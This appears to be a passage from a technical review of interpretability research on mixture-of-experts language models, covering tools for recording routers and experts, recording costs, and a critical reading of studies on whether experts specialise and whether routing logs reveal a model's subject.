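OrigaMI offers the router's raw scores as one of its eight access points. Blum and colleagues included these scores after surveying 20 interpretability methods, among them SteerMoE, which changes a model's behaviour by intervening in its routing. Most of the methods they list read or change the output of the whole feed-forward layer, and none of the access points they describe provides the separate outputs of experts.

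| Tool | Main strength | Routers and experts |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Detailed access to small models | Only where its developers have re-implemented the architecture |
| NNsight | Any PyTorch module, and gradients | Yes, where the model's code keeps them separate |
| vLLM-Lens | Fast on several servers | No, without editing the code |
| vLLM's routing record | Small slowdown | Identity of chosen experts only |
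| DMI-Lib | Many recording points | Possible in principle; the published comparison covers a dense model |
| OrigaMI | Attention scores, control per request | Router scores |
| interp-engine | Same access points for all models | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Desai and colleagues' system | Logit lens on several GPUs | No; dense models only |

To record individual experts in the largest models, researchers currently have to run slower PyTorch code, modify a serving engine themselves, or record a layer's input and rerun that layer separately. The last option probably requires the fewest resources when a question concerns only a few layers.

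### Who can afford it

GPU rental prices differ widely between providers and contracts, so GPU-hours are a more stable measure of cost. Goodfire's recording took ten servers with eight GPUs each for six hours, or 480 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost $1,440. This excludes writing the traces, failed attempts, storage, training the SAE and the salaries of engineers who can modify SGLang. Many university groups could afford the computing for a single recording, but it is harder to find 80 high-end GPUs that are free at the same time and 33 TB of fast storage.

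At the speed Goodfire achieved, its job would occupy every H200 on Delta, a cluster at the University of Illinois, for seven and a half hours. Delta has 64 H200s, in eight servers of eight, and NCSA's *Delta* describes it as the largest GPU resource of its type that the National Science Foundation supports. Delta measures its users' GPU time in units equal to one hour on an older A100 GPU. ACCESS's *NCSA Delta GPU* lists an hour on an H200 as three units, so the job would use about 1,440 units.

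NDIF runs on Delta and is free, so it is the easiest option for a researcher who has no GPUs and can work with the models it hosts. NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the remote service to people with a US affiliation or collaborator, but anyone can use the NNsight software on their own hardware.

Most researchers have worked on much smaller models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and compared the models they used by score on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where guessing earns 25%. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40%, although much better open-weight models were available. The survey predates vLLM-Lens and interp-engine, which have since removed much of the engineering work for methods that use the residual stream. These tools have not reduced the memory that models need, which keeps growing. Moonshot recommends at least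 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, which would take up every H200 in Delta.

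## Does each expert have a job that can be described?

The word "expert" suggests a specialist. If each expert in an MoE model did one thing that a person could name, a researcher could list the experts that processed a sentence and read the list as a rough account of the model's work. Researchers have proposed four descriptions of what an expert does:

- It handles a subject, such as medicine, law or programming.
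- It handles certain tokens, such as auxiliary verbs or punctuation, whatever the text is about.
- It carries out a narrow task, such as closing the brackets in mathematical formulas.
- It handles a bundle of unrelated things, such as program code and the names of spices.

If experts are bundles, a short label can be correct for some of an expert's tokens and still mislead about the rest.

### Early evidence

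Mistral's engineers looked for subject specialists in Mixtral by comparing how it routed text from different parts of the Pile, a large public collection that includes research papers, program code and web pages. They found little variation between the parts and concluded that routing follows syntax more closely than topic, according to *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026). *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of OpenMoE, another early open model, also found no coherent pattern by topic, language or task, but did find experts that favoured special characters or auxiliary verbs. In contrast, *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) lists the developers of OLMoE, a small open model with 64 experts per layer, among those who report specialisation by subject.

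The number of experts may explain some of this disagreement. Mixtral has only eight per layer, and Olson and colleagues suggest that the early models, with 8 to 32, had too few for fine specialisation. They also mention that some models with random routing perform about as well as models with a learned router, so a model can work well even if nobody could describe its experts' jobs. In the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed hash assigns the experts, so the token view is true by construction, but each expert's set of tokens is arbitrary.

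### Word meaning and routing in DeepSeek-R1

Olson and colleagues at Intel tested whether routing depends on what a word means or only on which word it is. Most studies of experts use small models, but theirs included the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, alongside DeepSeek-V2-Lite, two sizes of Mixtral, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick.

In one experiment, researchers kept the word the same while varying its meaning. They used 1,000 sentence pairs from WiC, a data set in which the two sentences share a word that has either the same sense in both or a different sense in each. For example, "carry" has different senses when a person carries camping gear and when sound carries over water. The researchers prompted the model to define the word as used in its sentence, and they supplied the start of the reply, ending with the word itself. For R1, the supplied text was the start of a reasoning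 trace.

They then counted the experts that the two sentences had in common at each layer. Let o be that number, k the number of experts chosen per token and N the number of routed experts. Two random selections share k²/N experts on average, so the researchers calculated

overlap score = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

which is 0 at chance level and 1 when the two selections are identical. In R1, k is 8 and N is 256, so chance alone gives an overlap of 0.25 experts. If two tokens share five experts, the score is (5 − 0.25) / 7.75 = 0.61. The correction matters when comparing models: in Mixtral, sharing one of two experts scores only 0.33, because chance already accounts for half an expert.

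The other experiment changed one word and kept the rest of the sentence the same. The replacements came from SWORDS, a data set of word substitutions that people have judged for similarity of meaning. For example, replacing "glorious" with "splendid" in "My last show was glorious!" keeps the meaning, while replacing it with "notable" changes it. The researchers compared how many experts each replacement shared with the original word.

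In both experiments and all six models, tokens with the same meaning shared more experts than tokens with different meanings, with p-values below 0.001 for WiC and below 0.0001 for SWORDS. The difference was largest in the middle layers, where R1 showed the clearest pattern. It tended to grow with model size, although Llama 4 Scout showed a strong effect for its size.

The effect is real but small. Olson and colleagues show its size only in a chart, on an axis labelled from 0 to 0.06. For R1, a difference of 0.06 is about half an expert out of eight, averaged over layers. On the WiC pairs, the charted scores for the two DeepSeek models are roughly 0.4 to 0.8. For R1, that would mean two uses of a word share three to six of the eight experts even when the senses differ. Most of the overlap therefore comes from something other than the sense, such as the word itself or the wording of the prompt.

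These results rule out a pure token view, in which "carry" would always go to the same experts, but they do not show that any expert has a job. The router scores experts by comparing directions, so it will tend to send similar activations to the same experts, and words with similar meanings have similar activations. That would produce the measured overlap even if each expert handled an arbitrary region of the activation space. The next section develops this possibility in its geometric account.

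Olson and colleagues also looked for experts that specialise in kinds of reasoning. They had R1 work through 100 steps of a simulated laboratory task and trained an SAE on 200,000 activations from layer 7, taken just before the router. One feature was active on "Wait", "bet", "probably" and "attempt", which they interpreted as a pattern of doubt and double-checking. The router sent the tokens that activated this feature mostly to a small set of experts. Expert 133, for instance, was among the five most frequent experts for eight of the ten tokens listed.

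The researchers' own tables give reasons to doubt their conclusion that experts specialise by thought process. The "Wait" feature was also active on "notes", "output" and "3". Experts 11, 15 and 90 appear for every token listed under a feature for analysing hypotheses, and for most of the tokens under a feature found through "UUID", a kind of computer identifier. These experts may just be active on much of the text, like the "standing committee" of experts that other researchers have described. The case study covers one layer and one task, so it can suggest a hypothesis about R1 but not confirm it.

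### Are neurons inside experts easier to read?

Herbst and colleagues at the University of Hamburg started with the neurons inside each expert. An expert processes only some of the tokens, so each of its neurons may have to represent fewer concepts than a neuron in a dense feed-forward network. They tested this with k-sparse probing, which trains a probe to recognise a concept from only k neurons. If one neuron is enough, the network has not spread that concept over many neurons.

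For each concept, the method works as follows:

1. Collect tokens with and without the concept, such as digits and non-digits.
2. For each neuron, calculate the difference between its average activation on the two groups.
3. Keep the k neurons with the largest differences, and train a probe on those alone.
4. Measure the probe's F1 score on tokens that it has not seen.

F1 combines precision P (the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct) with recall R (the share of real cases the probe finds). It equals 2PR / (P + R), and a perfect probe scores 1.

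The researchers tested six dense and six MoE models on 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), 20 elements of program code and 10 surface properties such as capital letters. They started with 5,000 tokens per concept, half of them positive, and tried values of k from 1 to 64. The MoE models scored higher in every category. The gap was widest with a single neuron, where the best experts often scored close to 1 and the dense models scored poorly.

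To check whether clean neurons were simply the result of having more parameters, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense OLMo-7B. Both have about 7 billion parameters, but OLMoE uses only 1 billion per token, while OLMo uses all of them. OLMoE's best neurons were clearly better. Scores also rose as models used a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 6%. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the industry's move towards sparser routing is also making models easier to interpret.

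### Problems with the comparison

The design favours MoE models in several ways. The probe had to separate all 5,000 tokens for a dense model, but only the tokens that the router had sent to the expert for an MoE model. The researchers restricted the tokens this way to measure what the expert itself represents, but it means that the router had already done part of the sorting.

Filtering can also unbalance the positive and negative tokens, and the paper describes no step to rebalance them. If a share p of the tokens are positive, a probe that labels every token positive has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p). This is 0.67 when half of the tokens are positive, but 0.95 when 90% are. An expert that receives mostly verbs could therefore score well on "verb" without having a neuron for verbs.

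Choosing the best result gives MoE models another advantage. For each concept, the researchers took the best layer of a dense model, but the best expert from any layer of an MoE model. The dense Qwen3-4B has 36 layers to choose from, while Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, with 128 in each of 48 layers. Each expert is also tested on fewer tokens. With even routing, an expert would receive about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, leaving 78 for testing after training, compared with 1,250 for the dense model.

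Suppose that every probe in both models is truly 85% accurate and that their errors are independent. The best of 36 probes, each with 1,250 test tokens, would score about 87% by luck, while the best of 6,144 probes, each with 78 test tokens, would score about 97%. Real probes make related errors, which reduces the effect, but the comparison would still favour the MoE model even if both models had equally clean neurons. The bias from picking the best probe also grows with the number of experts, and Mixtral has only 256 in total, so the bias could produce part of the trend with sparser routing.

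The OLMo comparison has the same weakness. It matches the total number of parameters but not the number of neurons, because OLMoE's neurons are smaller. OLMoE has about 1.05 million neurons in its experts and OLMo-7B has 352,000 in its feed-forward layers, so a search for a clean neuron covers about three times as many candidates in OLMoE. A fairer test would divide a dense model's neurons and tokens into groups of the same size as the experts' and choose the best group in the same way.

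A high score with one neuron shows that some expert has a neuron that tracks the concept among the tokens sent to that expert. It doesn't show that this neuron responds only to that concept, or that a typical neuron in the model is as clean. The results are still consistent with Herbst and colleagues' explanation, but they don't establish how large MoE models' advantage is.

The study also leaves out the largest models. DeepSeek-V3 was too big for the researchers' hardware, so the largest model they tested was Mixtral-8x7B, with 47 billion parameters. They expect the findings to hold for V3 because its routing is about as sparse as in the models they tested. In fact it is sparser than in any of them, since V3 uses 3% of its routed experts per token. If the trend toward cleaner neurons with sparser routing is real, V3's neurons should be cleaner still, but the trend partly reflects the method,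 so it can't safely be extended to V3.

Recent work on dense models has also narrowed the contrast. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued in October 2026 that most neurons in modern language models are understandable. A preliminary audit of the dense model Qwen3-32B found one main job for roughly 90% of its neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately. In November, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with feed-forward neurons as with SAE features. How clean the neurons are depends partly on the definition. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects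 in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose.

### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then tried to describe entire experts. They argue that an expert with fairly clean neurons that processes a restricted set of tokens should have a coherent overall role, and that labelling experts takes far fewer resources than training SAEs for every layer.

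To label an expert, they first looked for text where it had the most effect. They ranked tokens by gᵢ(x)‖Eᵢ(x)‖, the length of the expert's output multiplied by its routing weight, which is the size of the change the expert makes to the residual stream. Router selection alone doesn't show this effect, because a selected expert can still return a vector close to zero. They searched about 2 million tokens in snippets of 32 and kept the 40 snippets with the strongest effects. They then gave 20 of these to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, along with the words that the expert promoted according to the logit lens, and the model wrote a one-sentence label.

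The same language model then tested the label on 20 new snippets, ten from the expert's strongest snippets and ten from the strongest snippets of other experts in the layer. The researchers labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, from the Chinese company Baidu. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8. The Qwen model, which has the sparsest routing of the three, had the highest average.

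The labels suggest that experts do narrow tasks. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX, and its label received the maximum score of 1. Another completes terms from role-playing games, such as "DR" for damage reduction. A Qwen expert responds to descriptions of Iranian provinces, counties and districts. Some experts in early layers join word fragments, such as the endings of chemical names. On this view, earlier researchers disagreed because a task can be confined to one subject and still look like a rule about tokens.

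A label can score well and still describe an expert incorrectly. The label for one OLMoE expert, "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", scored 0.88. On closer examination, the researchers found that this expert responds to letter patterns inside names, such as "iy" and "az", and promotes similar fragments. Its effect is strongest on many Asian and African names because they often contain those patterns. Another label failed, with a score of 0.38. It described endings in brand names and technical terms, but the expert responds to whatever follows beginnings such as "up", "off" and "we".

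The researchers also tried to separate tasks from subjects numerically. They grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the tokens each expert promotes differed from the average for its layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The LaTeX expert scored 0.05 with 10 clusters and 0.35 with 5,000, and late layers in general scored much higher with narrow clusters. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that experts specialize in tasks, since a subject specialist should stand out even with broad clusters. However, this kind of score tends to rise with finer clusters for any unusual expert, because merging clusters can only hide differences. The broad clusters also may not correspond to subjects. The paper's one example from the set of 10 consists of word stems such as "analys" and "synth".

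### The trigger-target test

A label can fit the texts that activate an expert most without predicting the expert's effect on the output. Herbst and colleagues tested this with new sentences written from the labels alone. Each sentence has a trigger word, where the expert should become active, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room".

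One study tested ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers, using 20 sentences written for each expert, 600 in all. For each sentence, it estimated how much every expert in the layer raised the target word's score and ranked the experts accordingly. The expert whose label matched the sentence ranked first or among the top eight in most cases. The router did not select that expert in 80% of cases on sentences written for other experts.

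The matched sentences are encouraging because the labels predicted routing on text that was not used to write them. The other numbers are weaker than they look. OLMoE selects eight experts per token, and only those eight can contribute, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert. With even routing, the router would leave out any given expert for 87.5% (56/64) of tokens, so leaving it out in 80% of the control cases is no sign of selectivity. First place is the informative result, but it depends on an estimate of each expert's direct effect on the vocabulary scores, and the researchers did not remove the expert to see whether the model's prediction changed.

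### Experts as bundles of unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert must handle many narrow topics and patterns, which they call micro-domains, because text contains far more of them than any layer has experts. If experts specialise by subject, one might receive anatomy, diseases and surgery. Under their Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, an expert instead handles micro-domains with little in common, much like a polysemantic neuron.

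They tested this on OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b, using SAE features to stand for micro-domains. For each expert, they looked for the features that cause the router to choose it. An expert is selected when its router score h exceeds a threshold τ, so that the margin h − τ is positive. If h is 2.0, τ is 1.5 and one feature contributes 0.8 to the margin, removing that feature would change the margin from 0.5 to −0.3, and the expert would not be selected. They estimated these contributions with gradients and kept the features that helped an expert most when it was selected, compared with when it was not. They assigned each feature to at most one expert.

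Next they took each expert's 20 most predictive features, had a language model describe them, and grouped the descriptions for all experts in the layer into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one cluster. Features picked at random would fall into about 16.6 clusters on average (50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰)). The actual averages were 11.3 for layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for layer 15 of OLMoE.

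These numbers are strong evidence against one subject per expert. They are also below the 16.6 expected by chance, so the experts' features are somewhat grouped. The amount of grouping is uncertain because the 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size. If some clusters are much larger than others, random features fall into fewer of them, and the experts' features may be almost as varied as a random selection. Taking exactly 20 features could also exaggerate the variety if only the first few matter much for some experts.

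A second test on gpt-oss-20b repeated Mistral's comparison with about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. Some experts received a clearly disproportionate amount of computer code or research papers, but most received each kind of text at close to its share of the collection. If experts specialised in these subjects, most would receive almost nothing from a given part and a few would receive many times its share.

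Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why unrelated features might share an expert:

1. Features that rarely appear together interfere less. An expert can use the same neurons for injuries and for electronic components if almost no token involves both. Two medical features are often active on the same token, so they would get in each other's way inside one expert. This is the usual explanation of superposition in neurons, applied to experts.
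2. Load balancing pushes related tokens apart. A small training batch contains only a few subjects, but the balancing penalty rewards the router for using all the experts on it. Tokens from one subject must then go to many experts, and each expert receives pieces of many subjects over the course of training.

The argument from load balancing depends on how a developer trains the model. OLMoE's batches contain 4 million tokens, enough to cover many subjects, so the pressure from load balancing should be weak. OpenAI has not published the batch size for gpt-oss. DeepSeek-V3 balances load mainly by adjusting biases between training steps rather than by applying a penalty. If load balancing were the main cause, V3's experts should be freer to specialise by subject than those of a model that enforces balance within small batches. The argument from interference applies to all of these models. The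 paper does not test either argument directly, for example by training the same model with different batch sizes.

RouterInterp, the researchers' labelling method, uses the bundles instead of looking for one theme. It takes 45 features per expert. For each feature, it shows a language model passages where the feature is active and the router selects the expert, and passages where the feature is active but the router does not select the expert. The language model then writes one description that covers all the distinct cases. The description of an expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b lists injuries such as bruises, technical and mathematical notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes and resistors.

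For each expert, another language model used the description to judge which of 100 passages contained tokens that the router had sent to that expert; 15 of them did. The table gives the average F1 scores for these judgments.

| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Token statistics | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Herbst and colleagues' labels | 0.38 | 0.31 |
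| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Token statistics here means the 100 tokens that the router most often sends to the expert. On gpt-oss-20b, RouterInterp's descriptions matched about 64% of the positive passages, but fewer than half of the passages they matched were positive. They are the best descriptions in the comparison, but they still leave much of the routing unexplained. They are also long, and increasing the number of features from 25 to 45 added about 90 tokens to the average description but only 0.03 to its score.

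### Do the two studies conflict?

Some of the disagreement comes from scoring. Herbst and colleagues tested labels on equal numbers of positive and negative snippets, where always answering "active" gets an F1 of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positives in 100, which is close to how often the router selects an expert and lowers that baseline to 0.26. A description with 64% recall and 47% precision on this second test wrongly accepts about 13% of the negatives, so its F1 on a balanced set would be about 0.72. The gap between 0.49 and "above 0.8" is therefore much smaller than it appears.

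The remaining difference comes mainly from which tokens each group studied. Herbst and colleagues labeled each expert using the 40 snippets, out of roughly 62,500, in which it had its largest effect. If routing were even, an OLMoE expert would receive about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens, so the label describes a very small and unusual part of the tokens it processes. Lasy and colleagues sampled from everything the router sent to the expert. When they used Herbst and colleagues' method to make labels and tested them on this broader sample, 19% of the OLMoE labels scored zero because they were too narrow.

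Another difference is that RouterInterp describes when the router selects an expert, while Herbst and colleagues' labels describe what the expert does when its output is large. These can differ widely. The role-playing expert, for example, mostly receives ordinary words such as "and", "of" and "into", but its output promotes terms such as "raid" and "spell". Both descriptions would be correct for an expert that received many kinds of token, returned almost nothing for most of them, and made a large change in one narrow situation.

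The neuron results are compatible too. Lasy and colleagues point out that an expert can have a separate neuron for each of several unrelated concepts. Its neurons would then be monosemantic even though the expert as a whole is not.

The claim that one narrow task can sum up an expert is harder to reconcile with the bundle view, and neither study settles it. Lasy and colleagues grouped features by the meaning of their descriptions, which tests the subject view but may miss a shared task. For example, an expert that closes brackets in formulas, program code and legal citations has one task, but its features could fall into three clusters. Even the expert with bruises and diodes might partly fit this pattern, because many of its tokens are fragments of uncommon words, such as "bruis" and "infarct". Completing such words could be one of its tasks, although that would not explain the mathematical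 notation.

One way to decide would be to weight each token an expert receives by the size of the expert's output, then calculate what share of the total a single label covers. A share near 90% would support the task view, while one near 10% would mean that the label describes an exception. Neither group reports this share, so for now it is safer to treat a label as a guess about where an expert matters than as a summary of what it does.

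Lasy and colleagues cite studies in which a model kept most of its coding ability after half of its experts were removed, some experts responded mainly to one language, and disabling a few experts turned refusals on or off. These results show that certain experts matter for a behaviour, but they may also affect others. A developer who disables an expert to change one behaviour should therefore check for effects on unrelated text.

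Both groups worked with much smaller models than DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K3. RouterInterp's two models have 32 and 64 experts per layer, compared with 256 in V3 and 896 in K3. With more experts, each covers fewer micro-domains, and Lasy and colleagues cite a specially designed model whose routing became easier to interpret when the number of experts was very large. K3's experts could therefore have narrower roles than those in the published tests. But each token uses 16 of them, so explaining what happened to one token would require combining several experts' labels, even if each label were accurate.

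## Do routing patterns show what the model is working on?

A log of the router's choices could be useful even if nobody can say what any single expert does. If legal text always went to one group of experts and mathematics to another, an observer could use the log alone to tell which of the two the model was processing. The observer might also notice if a model that was supposed to be summarising a contract started using the experts usually chosen for code. The log is small, at under a kilobyte per token for DeepSeek-V3. Its usefulness for this purpose depends on what determines the router's choices.

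### DeepSeek's maps of subjects and experts

With V3, DeepSeek published some of the best-known evidence that routing patterns show what a model is working on. It ran three kinds of text from the Pile through two models and counted the tokens each expert received. It then divided each count by the number the expert would have received under perfectly even routing, so a load of 1 is average. Some experts had a high load on one kind of text and a low load on another.

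The maps show two models of about 16 billion parameters each, not V3 itself. The engineers used them to compare two ways of balancing load. One model had an auxiliary loss that penalised uneven use of experts within each text. The other used bias adjustments, which even out the load only over a whole batch. The second model's experts specialised more by subject, as one would expect from Lasy and colleagues' argument about load balancing.

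How much routing reflects the subject therefore depends partly on a training decision. V3 and V4 both use bias adjustments, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports a weight of only 0.0001 for the remaining penalty within each text. Their routing probably resembles that of the more specialised small model, but the maps do not show whether it does.

### Similar activations get similar scores

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) explains such patterns from the router's arithmetic. The router computes a token's raw scores as Px, where x is the token's activation and each row of the matrix P is the router's vector for one expert. This map is linear, so when two activations differ by d, their scores differ by Pd, and a small d can only produce a small difference in scores.

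Their Proposition 1 puts a limit on that difference:

‖Pxᵢ − Pxⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖

The left side is the distance between the scores of tokens i and j. Π keeps the part of a vector that lies along the main directions of the data, where activations are largest, and I − Π keeps the rest. ‖PΠ‖ is the most the router can stretch a vector in those main directions. The proof splits the difference between the activations into these two parts, applies P to each, and uses the triangle inequality. If the part outside the main directions is negligible, two tokens that are close along the main directions must get similar scores.

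The reverse does not hold. A counterexample is a router that sends two-dimensional activations to two experts, whose vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

| Token | Activation | Distance from A | Scores | Chosen expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 0 | 2, −2 | 1 |
| B | (2.1, 0.2) | 0.22 | 2.1, −2.1 | 1 |
| C | (2, 9) | 9 | 2, −2 | 1 |
| D | (−7, 0) | 9 | −7, 7 | 2 |

B is close to A and gets similar scores. C and D are equally far from A, but C gets exactly the same scores as A because it differs from A only in a direction the router does not read.

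V3's router turns 7,168 numbers into 256 scores, so activations can differ in at least 6,912 independent directions without changing any score. But training makes the router favour directions in which activations vary, so less information is lost than this count suggests.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested the idea on the middle layers of five MoE models, comparing all pairs of tokens within 16 web texts. Tokens with similar activations had similar scores, but tokens with different activations sometimes had similar scores too. The same held for whole texts when they compared 100 ordinary web pages with 100 pages of mathematics. Pages from different collections also had less similar activations than pages from the same one, which would explain why experts seem to specialize by subject. The researchers say in their abstract that similar activations are "both necessary and sufficient" to explain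 similar use of experts, but their plots only support "sufficient".

Even that is weaker for the last few experts chosen than for the first. Keeping only the 1,200 largest of 2,048 directions in the activations rarely changed the top-scoring expert, but it changed the sixth-ranked expert for more than 40% of tokens.

Proposition 1 would be true of any linear map, including a random one, so explaining routing patterns requires explaining the activations the router receives. A routing log is at least as hard to interpret as those activations, and it omits much of the information they contain.

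### What load balancing hides

Tokens in a text have much in common, and in many models their activations become more alike in later layers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick describe this by writing each activation as xᵢ = μ + ξᵢ, where all tokens share μ, and the individual parts ξᵢ average to zero. Their Proposition 2 concerns a router trained only to spread its load evenly over E experts. It states that Pμ must then be nearly the same for every expert, so that the shared part has no influence on which experts win. The derivation has three steps:

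1. A softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. When scores are small, each expert's share is about 1/E, plus 1/E times the amount by which its score exceeds the average score.
2. Averaging the shares over all tokens removes the individual parts, which leaves only the effect of μ.
3. The penalty for imbalance is then proportional to the squared differences between the entries of Pμ and their average, so it is smallest when all the entries are equal.

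Suppose two tokens have activations (1, 4) and (−1, 4), which share μ = (0, 4). With expert vectors (1, 1) and (−1, 0), expert 1 scores higher on both tokens, 5 to −1 on the first and 3 to 1 on the second. If training changes the vectors to (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5), the scores become 3 and 1 for the first token, and 1 and 3 for the second. The shared entry now adds 2 to every score, and each expert gets one token.

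Whether a routing log can show a text's subject depends on which tokens the load-balancing penalty compares. If it compares tokens within a single text, the router learns to ignore the subject because the tokens share it. In a large mixed batch, the subject differs between tokens and can still affect routing. This fits DeepSeek's maps, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer it as a possible explanation for why, in earlier work, models balanced over small batches used the same experts for every topic.

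The direct evidence is mixed. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with a balancing penalty, activations kept becoming more alike after layer 11 but router scores did not, because the router gave little weight to the shared direction. The researchers found no such suppression in Moonlight and Trinity Mini, which were trained without the penalty, but both models also used a different optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights). In Trinity Mini, activations did not become more alike with depth, so the router had less to suppress. The proposition also does not account for the rest of training, and the researchers expect real routers to weaken shared directions without removing them.

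### Where the obvious reading fails

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick measured how much different solutions to the same mathematics problem use the same experts. They took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 questions from HMMT, a student mathematics competition, and compared which experts the solutions activated in three MoE models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the routing. They scored the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of experts in both by the number in at least one. For example, two sets of 40 experts that share 30 score 30/50, or 60%.

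Solutions to the same question by different models scored about 60%, as did solutions to different questions by the same model. Only repeated solutions to one question by one model scored much higher. Routing therefore depended about as much on which model wrote the solution as on which problem it solved, so an observer could easily mistake a difference in style for a difference in content. Every question was competition mathematics, so these scores don't show that routing is unrelated to subject.

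Routing on the prompt is also a poor guide to routing during the response. The researchers gave a small MoE model, Ling-mini, pairs of requests that differed only in the concept to explain, the use of plain or mathematical language, or the language in which to solve a problem. While the model read the prompts, it used almost identical experts for both requests in each pair. Once it began to write, routing stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and routing on the prompt did not indicate which pairs would diverge. The paired prompts probably shared much of their wording, so their similar routing is not surprising. Still, anyone who logs routing only on a reasoning model's prompt will miss most of the variation.

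In its last layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to read a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI, as to read a passage on the history of Wimbledon. The researchers then ranked the experts by their use on one handwritten paragraph and removed 20 of the 32 in each of the last two layers. On prompts about four different topics, the model's prediction error rose by less than 10%. The error rose substantially when the text also included an answer, so the removed experts mattered once the model was writing.

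They attribute this to gpt-oss opening its reasoning in much the same way whatever the request, often with "We need to". The late layers may already be preparing this opening while the model reads the prompt, which would make their activations similar for all prompts. In support of this explanation, the effect weakened when the researchers removed the chat formatting, and they saw nothing comparable in a version of ERNIE-4.5 that does not write reasoning traces. They describe the problem as especially common in reasoning models, but their evidence comes mainly from gpt-oss. They produced a similar convergence in other models by repeating each text up to 12 times.

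### The standing committee

If a few experts process most tokens whatever the subject, the routing log will look similar for all subjects. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report such a group in three models and call it a standing committee. They sorted the 57 subjects of the MMLU test into nine fields, such as physics, humanities and law, and averaged the routing weights for each field. An expert was a candidate for a layer's committee if it was among the top k in at least eight of the nine fields. They kept each candidate that no other candidate beat on both average rank and steadiness of rank.

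The committees have one to five members. With even routing, three experts out of 64 would receive 4.7% of the routing weight, but these committees receive far more:

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Committee's share, by layer | Layers where it exceeds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 14.5% to 44.0% | 0 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 20.4% to 70.5% | 10 of 26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 14.2% to 67.0% | 5 of 48 |

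The researchers write that the committee consistently takes the majority of the routing, but in their layer-by-layer results it has a majority in only 15 of 90 layers.

The choice of token also matters. They recorded routing at the last token of each prompt, and multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, for instance with "Answer:". The same token in the same role is likely to have similar activations and so, by Proposition 1, similar routing. A committee found at that token may reflect the format of the test more than computation shared across subjects.

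To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with 1,000 web texts in ten languages. Small committees appeared again, receiving 12% to 66% of the routing in the 14 layers the researchers list, but only 8 of the 32 members found with MMLU in those layers were also members for the web texts. That is more than the one or so expected by chance, but few for a group supposed to serve every subject. The evidence supports heavy use of a few experts in each setting better than it supports a permanent committee.

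These experts affect the model's performance. When the researchers suppressed the committee in any one of the three layers they highlight in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the share of correct MMLU answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to more than a third. They acknowledge that they did not compare this with suppressing other experts, so the damage may not be specific to the committee.

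In OLMoE and Qwen3, committee experts often handled words such as "the", "which" and "suppose", while technical terms went to many different experts. This suggests that information about the subject may be easier to find among the less-used experts.

### Subject as a shift in proportions

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile these findings with the maps. They ran chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code through six MoE models. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including its expert's routing weight, and selected the top 6.25% in each layer for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Random selection would give about 6%.

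The neurons selected for only one kind of text were concentrated in certain experts. Depending on the model, those experts together received 3.7 to 26 percentage points more of the routing on new text of that kind than on other text. Each expert still served several subjects. The difference between subjects largely remained when Zhou and colleagues considered only words that appear in every subject, so vocabulary alone does not explain it.

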